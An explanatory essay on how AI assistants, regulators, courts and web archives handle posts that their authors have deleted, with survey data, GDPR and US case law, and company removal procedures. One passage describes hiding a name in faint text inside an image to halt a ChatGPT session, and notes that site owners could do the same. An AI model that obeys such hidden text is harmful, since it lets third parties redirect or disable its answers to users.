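The most direct evidence comes from research ethics. *Privacy in Public?* cites Fiesler and Proferes (2018), who surveyed Twitter users in July 2016 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They analysed answers from 268 people who mainly used public accounts. Of these, 27% said they would be uncomfortable if a study used one of their tweets. For a public tweet they had later deleted, 64% said they would be uncomfortable and 16% comfortable.

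Other answers suggest that how someone uses the text matters a great deal. About 21% would have been uncomfortable if researchers analysed their tweet among millions of others, compared with 47% if it was one of a few dozen. And 56% would have disliked a paper quoting their tweet with their username, against 26% for an anonymous quotation. If people feel the same way about AI, they may object less to a model training on their old post than to an assistant quoting it next to their name. That is a guess, since the survey was about academic studies. The participants also answered hypothetical questions, and mentioning deletion in a question may prompt people to object.

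People often delete things for dull reasons. In *Tweets are forever*, Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013) collected 1.6 million deleted tweets from 292,000 users over one week. Gummadi puts the share of tweets that users deleted within that week at 2.4%. The deleted tweets differed from the others in which apps people used to post them and how conversational they were, but motives can't be inferred from data like this. Twitter had no edit button at the time, so users had to delete a tweet and post it again to fix a typo.

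The 2020 survey by Minaei and colleagues did ask about motives. Of 191 participants in the US and Europe, 156 had deleted a social media post at some point. These were some of their reasons, and people could give several:

| Reason | Share of deleters who gave it |
| --- | --- |
| The post had become irrelevant | 64% |
| A spelling, grammar or factual mistake | 49% |
| Too little attention | 29% |
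| Cleaning up a profile for a new job | 23% |
| Drugs, alcohol or sex | 12% |
| Embarrassing content | 6% |
| Health | 5% |

The figures count people, not posts, so they don't show what share of deletions concerned health. They also rely on participants' memory and honesty, and someone who deleted a humiliating photograph might prefer to call it irrelevant. Even so, most deletions don't seem to be meant to hide secrets. Yet 51% of the participants agreed that deleting a post indicates that its content is sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to the person who deleted it. Readers seem to assume this more often than deleters' own accounts justify.

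### What deletion does to a post

Deletion can draw attention to what a person wanted to hide. Minaei and colleagues report in their 2017 paper on Lethe that press coverage of a 2011 tweet that the singer Ed Sheeran had deleted led him to leave Twitter for a while. They also report that Uneddit, a service for reading deleted Reddit comments, offered more than 942 million of them by August 2017. Journalists told the Columbia Journalism Review that deleting a tweet could provoke a worse reaction than leaving it up.

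Tools for honouring deletions can also draw attention to the deleted material. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) notes that Twitter's deletion notices to developers also let people detect deletions at scale. Anyone who had kept copies could use the notices to pick out the posts that their owners had wanted removed.

Lethe was a proposal to obscure that signal. A platform would hide every post from time to time, even if nobody had deleted it, so that an observer couldn't tell whether a missing post was gone for good. In the paper's calculations, which used Twitter data, posts were visible 95% of the time. If an observer flagged posts as deleted after they had been missing for more than 90 days, fewer than a fifth of the flagged posts would actually have been deleted.

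Assistants already leave out nearly everything they could say about a person, so if one answers a question about the woman's career without mentioning her illness, nobody learns that she deleted a post. But if it explains that it's withholding something she took down, it reveals the deletion. This is a strong argument against giving such notice for personal posts. Participants in the 2020 survey would probably agree, since they rated a company or government noticing their deletions almost a full point less acceptable, on a five-point scale, than other recipients noticing them.

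The harm may still be uncommon. Of the 156 people who had deleted posts, 54 knew that someone had noticed, and for 50 of them, those who noticed included friends. Nine participants reported discomfort as a result. But people can't report harm they never find out about, and both surveys took place before anyone could ask a chatbot to look up a stranger.

### Where the four views disagree

The table applies each view to four cases. In the last, the author has withdrawn nothing.

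| Case | Consent | Record | Context | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger asks about the woman's deleted post | Leave it out | Repeat it | Leave it out | Repeat it and mention the deletion |
| A cook has deleted a recipe from a blog | Leave it out | Repeat it | Repeat it | Repeat it and mention the deletion |
| A minister has deleted a campaign promise | Leave it out | Repeat it | Repeat it | Repeat it and mention the deletion |
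| An employer asks about an applicant's illness, from a post that is still up | Repeat it | Repeat it | Leave it out | Repeat it |

The consent and context views lead to the same conclusion about the woman, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ on the recipe. Nobody is worse off if an assistant repeats it, so the only reason to leave it out is that the cook wanted it gone. That wish is enough on the consent view. Someone who wants to know what harm repeating the recipe would do is closer to the context view, and should also worry about the applicant, who hasn't deleted anything.

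Defenders of the record view and the context view can disagree about facts as well as values. A defender of the record view might concede the woman's case on learning that the assistant was the only practical way to find her post, and a defender of the context view might give up her case on learning that every local paper had printed the story. Evidence won't settle the minister's case this way, because a strict believer in consent must either let the minister take back the promise or admit that the public's claim sometimes outweighs the author's.

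Most deletions are probably more like the recipe than the illness or the promise. An assistant that respected every deletion would usually lose little, and it wouldn't have to guess at anyone's motives. The harm would come mainly on the few occasions when someone powerful had deleted something that other people needed to know.

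## What does the law require, and how do AI companies apply it?

European law gives people the right to have information about themselves erased, but its exceptions usually wouldn't require erasing something like the minister's deleted promise. US law mostly protects people who repeat true information they obtained lawfully. AI companies generally apply the European rules by keeping a fact out of an assistant's answers, which is much easier than removing it from a model's weights.

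### The right to erasure

The main European rules are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. They bind organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, which means almost any information about an identifiable person. Purely personal activities are exempt, so the neighbour who mentions the woman's illness to an acquaintance breaks no rule, but the company behind an assistant is not exempt. The exemption depends on whether the activity is personal rather than on its scale, so a shop with a card file on 50 customers has to follow the rules too.

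Article 17 lets people demand erasure on six grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national data protection regulators, lists them in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Suppose the woman in the March example lives in the EU and writes to an AI company whose crawler copied her post.

| Ground for erasure | Would it help her? |
| --- | --- |
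| The organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose | Perhaps, though a developer may say it still needs varied text for training |
| She withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis | Probably not, since the developer never asked for her consent |
| She objects, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue | Probably her best ground |
| The organisation used the data unlawfully | Possibly, because health data has extra protection |
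| Another law requires erasure | Probably not |
| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | No, she is an adult |

Deleting a post is not one of the six grounds, so an AI company has no clear duty to act just because its crawler finds an error page where her post used to be. She will normally have to write to the company.

In the EU, a regulator can order an organisation to erase unlawfully used data even if nobody has requested it, according to *Right to be forgotten*, a factsheet the European Court of Human Rights wrote with an EU agency. The factsheet summarises a 2024 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on a Hungarian council that had obtained residents' data to hand out pandemic aid.

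The GDPR comes closest to the consent view in Article 7(3), which lets people withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawing it doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. If the woman had agreed in April to let a developer train on her post and changed her mind in June, training a model on it in May would still have been lawful. The developer would need some other legal basis to train on the post again in August, and might have to erase its stored copy under the second ground.

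AI developers rarely ask for consent to use public web pages. They usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own reasons against the interests of the people those pages describe. So the woman's best ground is an objection. Once she objects for reasons related to her situation, the developer has to show compelling grounds for continuing.

### Exceptions

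There are five exceptions to the right to erasure, in Article 17(3). An organisation may refuse if it needs the data for:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, where erasure would seriously harm that work
- legal claims

The first exception would normally cover the minister's promise, and the fourth matters to archives and scientists. The last is one reason a company may have to keep chats its users have deleted.

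These exceptions apply only as far as using the data is necessary. A developer may need billions of web pages to train a model, but it would have trouble arguing that it needs this woman's diagnosis. It could more plausibly argue that it can't find her post among the rest, but none of the five exceptions mentions that practical difficulty.

A request for erasure can also fail because other people rely on the published facts. In a 2017 case in the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet, Manni, an Italian businessman, wanted an official company register to stop showing his link to a bankrupt firm because it put off customers. The Court of Justice ruled that he had no right to erasure, since people need to know whom they are trading with, but that access might be limited in exceptional cases after enough time had passed. Like the French rule that makes authors pay for withdrawing a work,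 the ruling weakens a person's claim when others depend on the information.

### Telling others about an erasure

When an organisation has to erase personal data it made public, others may still have copies. Article 17(2) of the GDPR therefore requires the organisation to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants links and copies erased. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost, according to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission. People can also ask which recipients the organisation gave their data to.

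The Court of Justice applied the duty in 2022 to Proximus, a Belgian phone company that published directories. A subscriber asked Proximus to remove his details, but they reappeared after his phone operator sent Proximus an update. The court held that Proximus could be required to tell the operator and other directory publishers that he had withdrawn consent, and to take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

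An AI crawler is harder to reach than a phone operator with a standing arrangement. The website that hosted the woman's post may not know who copied it in April, and a crawler that copied it without an arrangement won't be on the website's list of recipients. Some publishers have had to contact Common Crawl themselves to get articles removed. It is also unclear whether pressing a delete button counts as an erasure request. If it doesn't, the host has no duty under Article 17(2) to tell anyone.

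### Delisting

Delisting began with *Google Spain* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the linked page is lawful and stays online. The case concerned Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. In 1998 the newspaper La Vanguardia published two notices of an auction of his property to recover social security debts, and more than a decade later a Google search for his name still led to them.

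The judges reasoned that a search for someone's name gives a structured overview of that person's life, which would otherwise be very difficult to put together. The US Supreme Court had a similar concern about compiling Charles Medico's criminal record. The European court went further by applying the idea to a private company that already had the information.

In September 2019 the court decided two more cases on the same day. *GC and Others* concerned four people whose requests Google had refused. The court held that a search engine must delist pages with sensitive data, such as health or religion, unless keeping the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. It added that a search engine may be allowed to link to data that people have plainly made public themselves, but that they can still object because of their particular situation. This is probably the closest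 the court has come to the woman's case. Her decision to publish in March weakens her claim, but she still has one.

Under *GC and Others*, a search engine may sometimes keep linking to an old report of an early stage in a prosecution, but it must at least arrange the results so that the current legal position comes first. An assistant could similarly state an acquittal first and mention the arrest afterwards, if at all.

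In the other case, *Google v CNIL*, France's regulator had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to delist pages worldwide. The court ruled that EU law requires Google to delist pages only across the EU, but that it must also at least seriously discourage people there from finding the links through non-EU versions of its site. National authorities may still order worldwide delisting in particular cases. An assistant that followed the same rule might withhold a fact from users in France but still give it to users in the United States.

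The European Data Protection Board's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet from June, sets out how search engines should decide today. Three of its examples are:

| Request | What the search engine should do |
| --- | --- |
| Someone wants to delist a company directory that still names them as staff ten years after they left | Delist it |
| An adult wants to delist an embarrassing forum post from when they were 14 | Delist it, unless an exception applies |
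| A senior official wants to delist an article about a recent corruption scandal | It may refuse |

When someone objects to a link because of their situation, the search engine has to prove that it has compelling reasons to keep it. Doubtful cases should therefore go in the individual's favor, which is fairly close to deference by default. But the search engine only has to act once it receives a request, and the forum post in the second example is still online. If its author had deleted it, the case for leaving it out of an assistant's answers would presumably be stronger.

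Delisting doesn't work quite the same way for assistants as it does for search engines. A delisted page can still come up in searches that don't include the person's name, which works reasonably well for a list of links. But a user could ask an assistant, "Which teachers in this town have written about having this illness?" and get the woman's name without typing it. A sensible equivalent would be to stop the assistant from connecting her name with her diagnosis, whether the user asks about her or about the illness. It could still draw on her account, without naming her, when someone asks what the illness is like.

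The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law for online platforms and search engines, leaves data protection rules intact. Designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine under that act therefore doesn't change anyone's right to erasure, but it does require OpenAI to assess wider risks to people's rights, including data protection.

European courts don't always favour removal, either. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Polish lawyer who wanted a newspaper article taken offline. The article accused him and another lawyer of getting rich from shady deals with politicians, and Polish courts had already found that it rested on insufficient information and violated the lawyers' rights. The European Court said it was not the role of judges to remove every trace of such publications, and that the lawyer hadn't asked for something milder, such as a note pointing to the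 rulings in his favour. The Belgian doctor won his case over Le Soir's archive ten years later, but he had asked only for his name to be removed from the article.

### Does a model contain personal data?

All of these duties depend on an organisation holding personal data. An organisation clearly holds it if the post is in an index or in the memory an assistant keeps for a user. Model weights are harder to classify, and regulators have disagreed about them. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data, and that people therefore have no right to erasure from the model itself.

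The EDPB rejected that as a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone might reasonably use:

1. extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
2. obtaining such data through questions to the model, whether or not the user meant to

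National regulators have to decide whether each model is anonymous, using the developer's evidence. The EDPB's opinion sets no numerical threshold for anonymity. If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to its weights as well as its answers. The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset, or the whole model if a milder measure wouldn't work.

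The test concerns what people can get out of a model, so extraction research is relevant to the law. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so a widely reported diagnosis could count as personal data in the weights while a post that nobody quoted would not. But the test applies to the model as a whole, so one memorised biography of someone else could be enough to make the model personal data, without showing that it holds anything about the woman.

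The GDPR can still apply to an assistant whose model is anonymous. If the assistant fetches her post from a cache and repeats the diagnosis, the company is using personal data, even if the model's weights contain none.

### How well organisations comply

During 2025, 32 European regulators asked organisations how they handled erasure requests. According to the European Data Protection Board, 764 organisations replied. Almost two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as average, and a few rated it high. Most of the organisations had received no requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Organisations also tended to refuse either very few requests or more than half of them.

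Organisations with high refusal rates may be acting in good faith. Regulators that took enforcement action found most refusals justified, and a tax office, for example, must keep many records by law. But more than a dozen regulators saw organisations misapply the exceptions. Some online newspapers cited freedom of expression but had no record of weighing it against the person's privacy. Other organisations closed a user's account, kept the data internally and considered the request complete.

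Half of the regulators who responded were worried about backups. Many organisations waited for old backups to be overwritten, and some had no procedure for handling erasure requests in backups. If such an organisation restores its system after a failure, data it erased last month can reappear. AI developers face a similar problem with old crawls. If a developer removes the woman's post from its current dataset but later trains on an untouched April copy, it undoes the erasure.

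These results probably make organisations in general look better than they are. The regulators contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 replies. At four regulators with long contact lists, response rates ranged from 0.6% to 14%. Some organisations may not have replied because they feared an investigation. The results are also weak evidence about AI companies, because 431 of the replies came from the public sector, about half of those from local authorities.

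### US law

American courts start from the right to publish. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a sheriff's department mistakenly put a report with a rape victim's full name in its press room, and a newspaper printed the name. A jury awarded her damages, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information only to protect an interest of the highest order. The Court did not say that true statements are always protected.

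*Martin v. Hearst* (2015) is closer to a case of withdrawn information. Police in Connecticut arrested Lorraine Martin and her two sons on drug charges in 2010, and local news outlets reported it online. Prosecutors later dropped the case against her. Under Connecticut law, the official records were then erased and she was deemed never to have been arrested. She asked the outlets to take down their stories, and when they refused, she sued for libel and invasion of privacy, among other things.

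The federal appeals court ruled against her. It held that the law could change her legal status and stop the state from using the arrest against her, but couldn't make a true report false. She also argued that the stories misled readers by leaving out that prosecutors had dropped the charges. The court disagreed, because the stories said only that police had arrested and charged her, and readers know that not everyone who is arrested is guilty.

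An assistant has less protection on that last point than a dated article does. Readers of a 2010 news story can see that it describes 2010, but an assistant that summarised it today as "she faces drug charges" would be stating something false. Accurate reports of an erased arrest seem safe in the US, but an assistant that repeats one should at least give the date and the outcome if it knows them.

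California gives people more control than most states. Its Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. A 2024 amendment, in force since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it, which is fairly close to the EDPB's position on weights. But the act doesn't count information as personal if a business reasonably believes that the person lawfully made it available to the general public. That excludes much of what models learn from the web, probably including the woman's post, at least when the crawler copied it. The act doesn't specify whether the post regains protection if she deletes it.

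Two other California laws are narrower. One, in force since 2015, lets people under 18 remove posts they made on a site where they are registered, but the site doesn't have to remove copies that someone else posted. The other, the Delete Act, lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The requests may remove some profiles that assistants find on the web, but they wouldn't apply to an AI company unless it was a broker itself.

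### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept requests from people who have never used their products. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains much more about how the company decides than Anthropic's privacy page about its training data does.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people can ask for | To keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers | Erasure or correction of training data, or help with personal data in Claude's answers |
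| What they should send | Proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to the chats concerned | Name, email address and details such as screenshots, the prompt or web addresses |
| Published criteria | Nine factors, with no single one always decisive | Local law and the circumstances of the request, with public interest as an example of a reason to refuse |
| Stated limits | It can't investigate disputed facts, and websites and search engines are unaffected | It has limited ability to find one person's data in its training material |

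OpenAI's nine factors resemble the tests that European courts use for delisting. The factors include the person's role in public life, how old and how sensitive the information is, whether it comes from an official source, and whether the person was a child at the time. Most of them would favor the woman. She is a private individual, and OpenAI lists health conditions as an example of sensitive information. But OpenAI gives sensitive information particular weight if the person didn't intentionally make it public, and she made hers public intentionally.

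The factors don't include whether the author has deleted the information. Deletion could count indirectly, as evidence that the information is no longer relevant or still harms her, but she would have to make that argument herself. A developer could easily fix this by asking on the request form whether the original is still online, and checking the answer.

The procedure also requires a lot of work from her. She has to find a chat in which ChatGPT mentions her illness, although strangers may get answers that she never sees. She then has to tell the company about the illness and send proof of identity. OpenAI has good reasons for some of this, since a fraudster could otherwise hide accurate reporting by pretending to be the person described. It also fits a 2022 Court of Justice ruling on search engines, under which people who dispute a page's accuracy have to provide reasonable evidence and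 the search engine doesn't have to investigate. But when someone objects on privacy grounds, the company has to justify itself, and people reading OpenAI's instructions could easily think that the burden was all theirs.

Anthropic explains its limits on technical grounds, saying that it doesn't link personal data it collects incidentally to particular individuals, that models don't store text like a database, and that a finished model can't look things up in its training data. All of that can be true of a model that still recites a memorised passage. The EDPB's test is whether someone could obtain the data, so the lack of a database entry doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's account is still useful to people making a request, because they can learn from it that the company can act more easily if they cite a specific answer than if they give only a name.

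OpenAI promises to stop information appearing in answers (suppression). It does not promise to remove the information from the weights, and removing one person's information is technically difficult. Suppression may still do much to meet the EDPB's test, because it makes users less likely to obtain the data by asking. It does not stop someone who has the weights from extracting the data directly. That risk is small for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filter.

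### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would start an answer, stop and show an error. They soon found other names it couldn't write, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

OpenAI confirmed part of the explanation. It said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged David Mayer's name, and it fixed the problem within days. It also told TechCrunch that internal privacy tools were involved and that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It gave no further detail about how the tools worked.

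The rest was guesswork, though some guesses were more plausible than others. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had in fact exposed. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment allegation that ChatGPT invented about him. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. A company might understandably have blocked those three names after a complaint. For David Mayer, many users suspected the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who told the Guardian that he had made no request. Others pointed to a late theatre historian named David Mayer, who had been confused with a wanted militant who used that name as an alias.

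Whatever OpenAI's reasons for blocking these names, an outright block is a poor way to honour an erasure request. It affects everyone who shares the name, and it removes harmless facts along with the disputed one. It can also draw attention to the person, as happened here. Riley Goodside, a specialist in writing prompts, showed another weakness when he stopped a ChatGPT session by hiding "David Mayer" in faint text in an image. A website owner could have tried the same trick to stop ChatGPT summarising a page.

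OpenAI may have had little choice at the time. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI said it couldn't block the date without blocking everything else about the person. OpenAI's current procedure asks people to identify the specific details they want removed, which suggests that it now aims to remove information more precisely. An assistant that can check a draft answer before showing it could answer a question about the woman's career without mentioning her diagnosis.

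### Deletion duties by contract

A website can also require AI companies to respect deletions as a condition of using its data. Reddit does this through its Compliance API, an automatic feed that notifies licensed companies when a user deletes a post or comment so that they can delete their copies. This has roughly the same purpose as Article 17(2), but it applies wherever the user lives and whether or not the post contains personal data, so it would cover a recipe as well as a diagnosis.

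The feed only reaches companies that sign up. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had copied posts to train Claude without a licence. LexBlog gives the alleged period of copying as December 2021 to October 2024. Reddit says in its complaint that Anthropic never connected to the feed, according to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*. The complaint contrasts Anthropic with Google and OpenAI, which paid for access and agreed to respect deletions, according to *Reddit sues Anthropic over AI scraping that retained users’ deleted posts*. Reddit also alleges that Anthropic's bots returned to the site more than 100,000 times in the months after the company said in July 2024 that it had blocked them, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*.

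These are allegations, and Reddit has a financial interest in them because it sells licences. It's also unclear how much the feed would have achieved. A company that receives a deletion notice can delete its stored copy of the post and leave it out of the next training run, but that doesn't change models already trained on it.

So far the two companies have mostly fought about which law applies. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025), Anthropic pointed out that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, and argued that it had therefore presented a copyright claim as something else. This matters because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. A state claim survives only if it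 involves an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copying claim.

Judge Trina Thompson sided with Reddit in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court in San Francisco. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she found an extra element in each of the five claims, including breach of contract and interference with Reddit's contracts with its users. In the interference claim, the most relevant one here, Reddit says it promised to protect its users' privacy and that Anthropic got around the technical measures meant to do so. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) identifies this as the claim's extra element.

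The order decided where the case should be heard, and no trial has yet tested Reddit's factual claims. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds both companies and that Anthropic knowingly disrupted Reddit's relationship with its users, but Rijo notes that those statements rest on Reddit's own allegations. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at the hearing when he called the contract an alleged bargain.

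Anthropic raised the copyright argument again in the state court in June and asked the court to dismiss the suit. The company argued that Reddit was trying to enforce rights that duplicate and conflict with copyright law, according to MLex's summary of the filing, *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, found him receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but saw no sign of how he would rule.

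If Anthropic wins on this point, websites will find it much harder to enforce their users' deletions against companies that never took a licence. The users own the copyright in their posts and could sue, but few people would go to court over a deleted comment. If Reddit wins, other sites will have a reason to require deletion in their terms. Even then, the right to enforce that requirement would belong to the site, which could drop it from its next licence without asking its users.

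## What do web archives do when an owner wants a page gone?

Web archives had handled removal requests for two decades before anyone could ask a chatbot about a deleted page. They save pages because pages disappear from the web, so they lean towards the record view, that deleting a text doesn't undo its publication. But the largest, the Internet Archive, has long let some owners remove old pages from public view. The way owners prove that a page is theirs has changed.

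### Robots.txt and the Oakland policy

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the top level of a website, in which the site's operator lists what crawlers should leave alone. Two lines are enough to turn one crawler away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: ia_archiver
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a crawler that collected pages for the Internet Archive, and the slash stands for every page on the site. Website operators have used such files since 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published the formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, in 2022. Under it, the rules are requests and don't control access, so a crawler that ignores them can still fetch the pages.

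The file was meant for future visits, but the Oakland Archive Policy extended it to copies that an archive already had. A group of archivists, lawyers and digital rights advocates worked on the policy at a meeting in December 2002. UC Berkeley's *Recommendations for Managing Removal Requests And Preserving Archival Integrity* (2002) gives the text, along with instructions for the Wayback Machine:

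1. The site's operator adds a robots.txt file that shuts out the archive's crawler.
2. The operator submits the site's address on a web form.
3. The archive stops collecting the site and takes its existing copies out of the Wayback Machine.
4. The archive keeps a record of the request but doesn't publish it.

The file also served as proof of ownership, since normally only someone who runs a site can change it. The operator didn't have to give a reason. Other people had to meet a stricter test:

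| Who asks | What the policy tells archivists to do |
| --- | --- |
| The operator of a private site, typically over privacy, defamation or embarrassment | Hide the pages and keep the request private |
| Someone else who claims copyright | Check whether the original page has come down, comply if the claim looks valid, and try to make the request public |
| Someone who objects to controversial content | Generally refuse |
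| Someone whose confidential data a third party made public, such as a patient of a medical practice that closed | Generally treat the request like one from the author |
| A government | Try to comply with court orders, and otherwise challenge censorship |

The different rules on publicity make sense. Publicity lets readers find out and object when a stranger gets a page removed, but if a woman hides her own page about an illness, a public list of requests would expose what she wanted to hide. The check on copyright claims is also sensible and would have helped with the false claim against Press Gazette, whose article was still online.

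But the policy let powerful owners hide things as easily as private people could. An early Internet Archive notice, *exclusions from the wayback machine*, reports that the Archive removed some materials after lawyers for the Church of Scientology asserted ownership of them.

### Why the Archive moved away from robots.txt

The Wayback Machine applied a site's current robots.txt file even to copies from ten years earlier. This caused serious problems when a domain changed hands. If a company bought the lapsed domain of a closed business and blocked crawlers, all the old site's pages disappeared from the Wayback Machine, even though the new owner had written none of them.

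Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, wrote in the April 2017 Internet Archive post *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* that people complained almost daily about sites that had disappeared from the Wayback Machine. One reader replied that a cybersquatter had bought his old domain and that he could no longer see his own site in the archive.

Graham's other reason was that site owners write most robots.txt files for search engines. The owner of a recipe site may block the print versions so that Google doesn't list each recipe twice, but not mind if an archive keeps them. The Archive had stopped consulting the files for US government and military sites a few months earlier, and he wrote that it was looking to do the same more widely. Boston College Law Library describes this as a decision to stop relying on robots.txt, which is a little stronger than what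 he wrote.

Pages have also disappeared from the Wayback Machine without their owners asking. *Reconstructing a website's lost past* (2016) found that the Archive had excluded the University of Bologna's site, although the university had made no request and didn't know of anyone who had. In CogDogBlog's *dont archive* (2016), Alan Levine describes being unable to view the early educational sites he had built for an Arizona college system. The Wayback Machine displayed a message giving robots.txt as the reason, but Graham later traced the problem to a glitch and fixed it. A message that seems to report an owner's choice may therefore be wrong.

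The Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, made a broader case against robots.txt in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (2025), a message to an IETF mailing list. He opposed adding rules about AI to the standard, partly because lawmakers might then make them binding. He argued that robots.txt often doesn't reflect a site's policy, because a technician adds a block to deal with a temporary problem and nobody removes it. He had spoken repeatedly with a deputy librarian of Congress about a block on public domain material on the library's website. The deputy librarian couldn't get the block removed, even though it wasn't library policy.

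Kahle also pointed out that on a site with many authors, such as Facebook, the robots.txt file gives the platform power over everyone's pages. If the woman in the March example had posted on a social network, she would have had no such file to edit.

Some archivists disagreed with the 2017 change. Ed Summers, on his blog inkdroid, called robots.txt an imperfect but necessary part of a conversation between publishers and archives. He accepted a stricter standard for governments, but noted that many publishers have far less power and that the file gave them a say. He also warned that sites would block the Archive's internet addresses instead, a form of blocking that outsiders can't see. *Bots, Seeds and People* (2016), a study of how archivists choose what to save, offers some evidence of such a conversation. When a robots.txt file hindered archivists' work, they would often contact the people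 running the site, who sometimes changed the file. One site's owner began keeping old material online instead of replacing it.

Kahle is probably right that a block is poor evidence of what an owner wants. But that doesn't help the blogger who did want her old pages hidden, and who could edit a text file more easily than argue with an archive. David Rosenthal suggested a compromise in *Selective Amnesia* (2018), on DSHR's Blog. Archives would obey a block aimed at them when collecting new pages. Anyone who wanted to hide copies the site had allowed at the time would have to ask, and show that they had owned the content.

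### What the Internet Archive asks for now

The Archive's current procedure is close to Rosenthal's suggestion. According to Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, the owner of a site or account should email the pages' URLs, the period they want excluded and the period when they controlled the site. Staff review the request but don't guarantee an outcome. The Archive also accepts other kinds of removal request and has a separate process for people whose intimate images were published without consent.

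A person's claim over an archived copy depends mainly on when they controlled the page. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* defines control as holding the domain name, the hosting account, or the user account that posted the page at the relevant time. A company that buys a lapsed domain in 2026 therefore has no claim over a copy from 2016.

The woman in the March example would qualify if she posted from her own account. If her brother wrote the post, she would have a harder time because, according to the form, a mention of someone's name is typically not enough. She could still write to the Archive, but she would have a clearer right to object with European search engines. To use the procedure, she also has to know that the Archive has a copy, and someone who deletes a post and sees an error page has no particular reason to look for one.

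### Hiding a copy without destroying it

An archive can grant a removal request without deleting its copy. The University of Calgary has collections of archived websites on Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for libraries. The university keeps everything unless there is a copyright concern or the material breaks its collecting rules. If it withdraws a site, the site leaves the university's collection and the public can no longer view it, but Archive-It doesn't delete the copy.

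Archives can also hide only some copies of a site. In the Archive-It support thread "Suppressing *some* of the crawls for a seed", a librarian reported that someone had bought the address of a COVID-19 information site and put it to another use. Staff hid the copies made after April 2023 and left the earlier ones available.

The main advantage of hiding a page is that the archive can undo a mistake. If a forged request gets a page hidden, staff can restore it once somebody complains. The Tufts Archival Research Center temporarily takes material out of public view while it looks into a rights question. The Digital Library Federation's *Takedown Policy Template* lists a milder option, much like delisting, of keeping an item online but removing it from search.

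A hidden copy is less reassuring for the person who wants the page gone, because staff can still see it, a security failure could expose it, and a later librarian could decide to reopen it. Hiding the page also may not be enough where the law requires erasure. European regulators criticised organisations that closed an account but kept the data, although archives have their own exception.

Libraries also differ on who may request removal. Calgary invites copyright holders to contest the inclusion of their sites and refers third parties to the website's owner. Stanford University Libraries' *Takedown protocol for sensitive information in Stanford digital collections* (2020) allows requests from living people whose private information is exposed, or from someone acting for a child or an incapacitated relative. University officials review each request, starting with the university archivist.

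Stanford's libraries won't correct mistakes in a document or black out part of it. They remove access only if there is a legal problem, a significant privacy risk such as an exposed Social Security number, or convincing evidence of a clear and imminent threat to someone's safety. The woman's diagnosis may not qualify, since she published it herself and embarrassment isn't one of these grounds.

An assistant can be more flexible than Stanford's libraries, which have to show a whole document or none of it because blacking out a name would alter a historical source. An assistant can leave one fact out of an answer without altering the source, so it can discuss a memoir without repeating a neighbour's address from page 40.

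### The Common Crawl dispute

Common Crawl, the archive that Pew used to study lost pages, publishes its snapshots as bulk files that anyone can download. AI developers have trained many models on these files, and several publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their articles.

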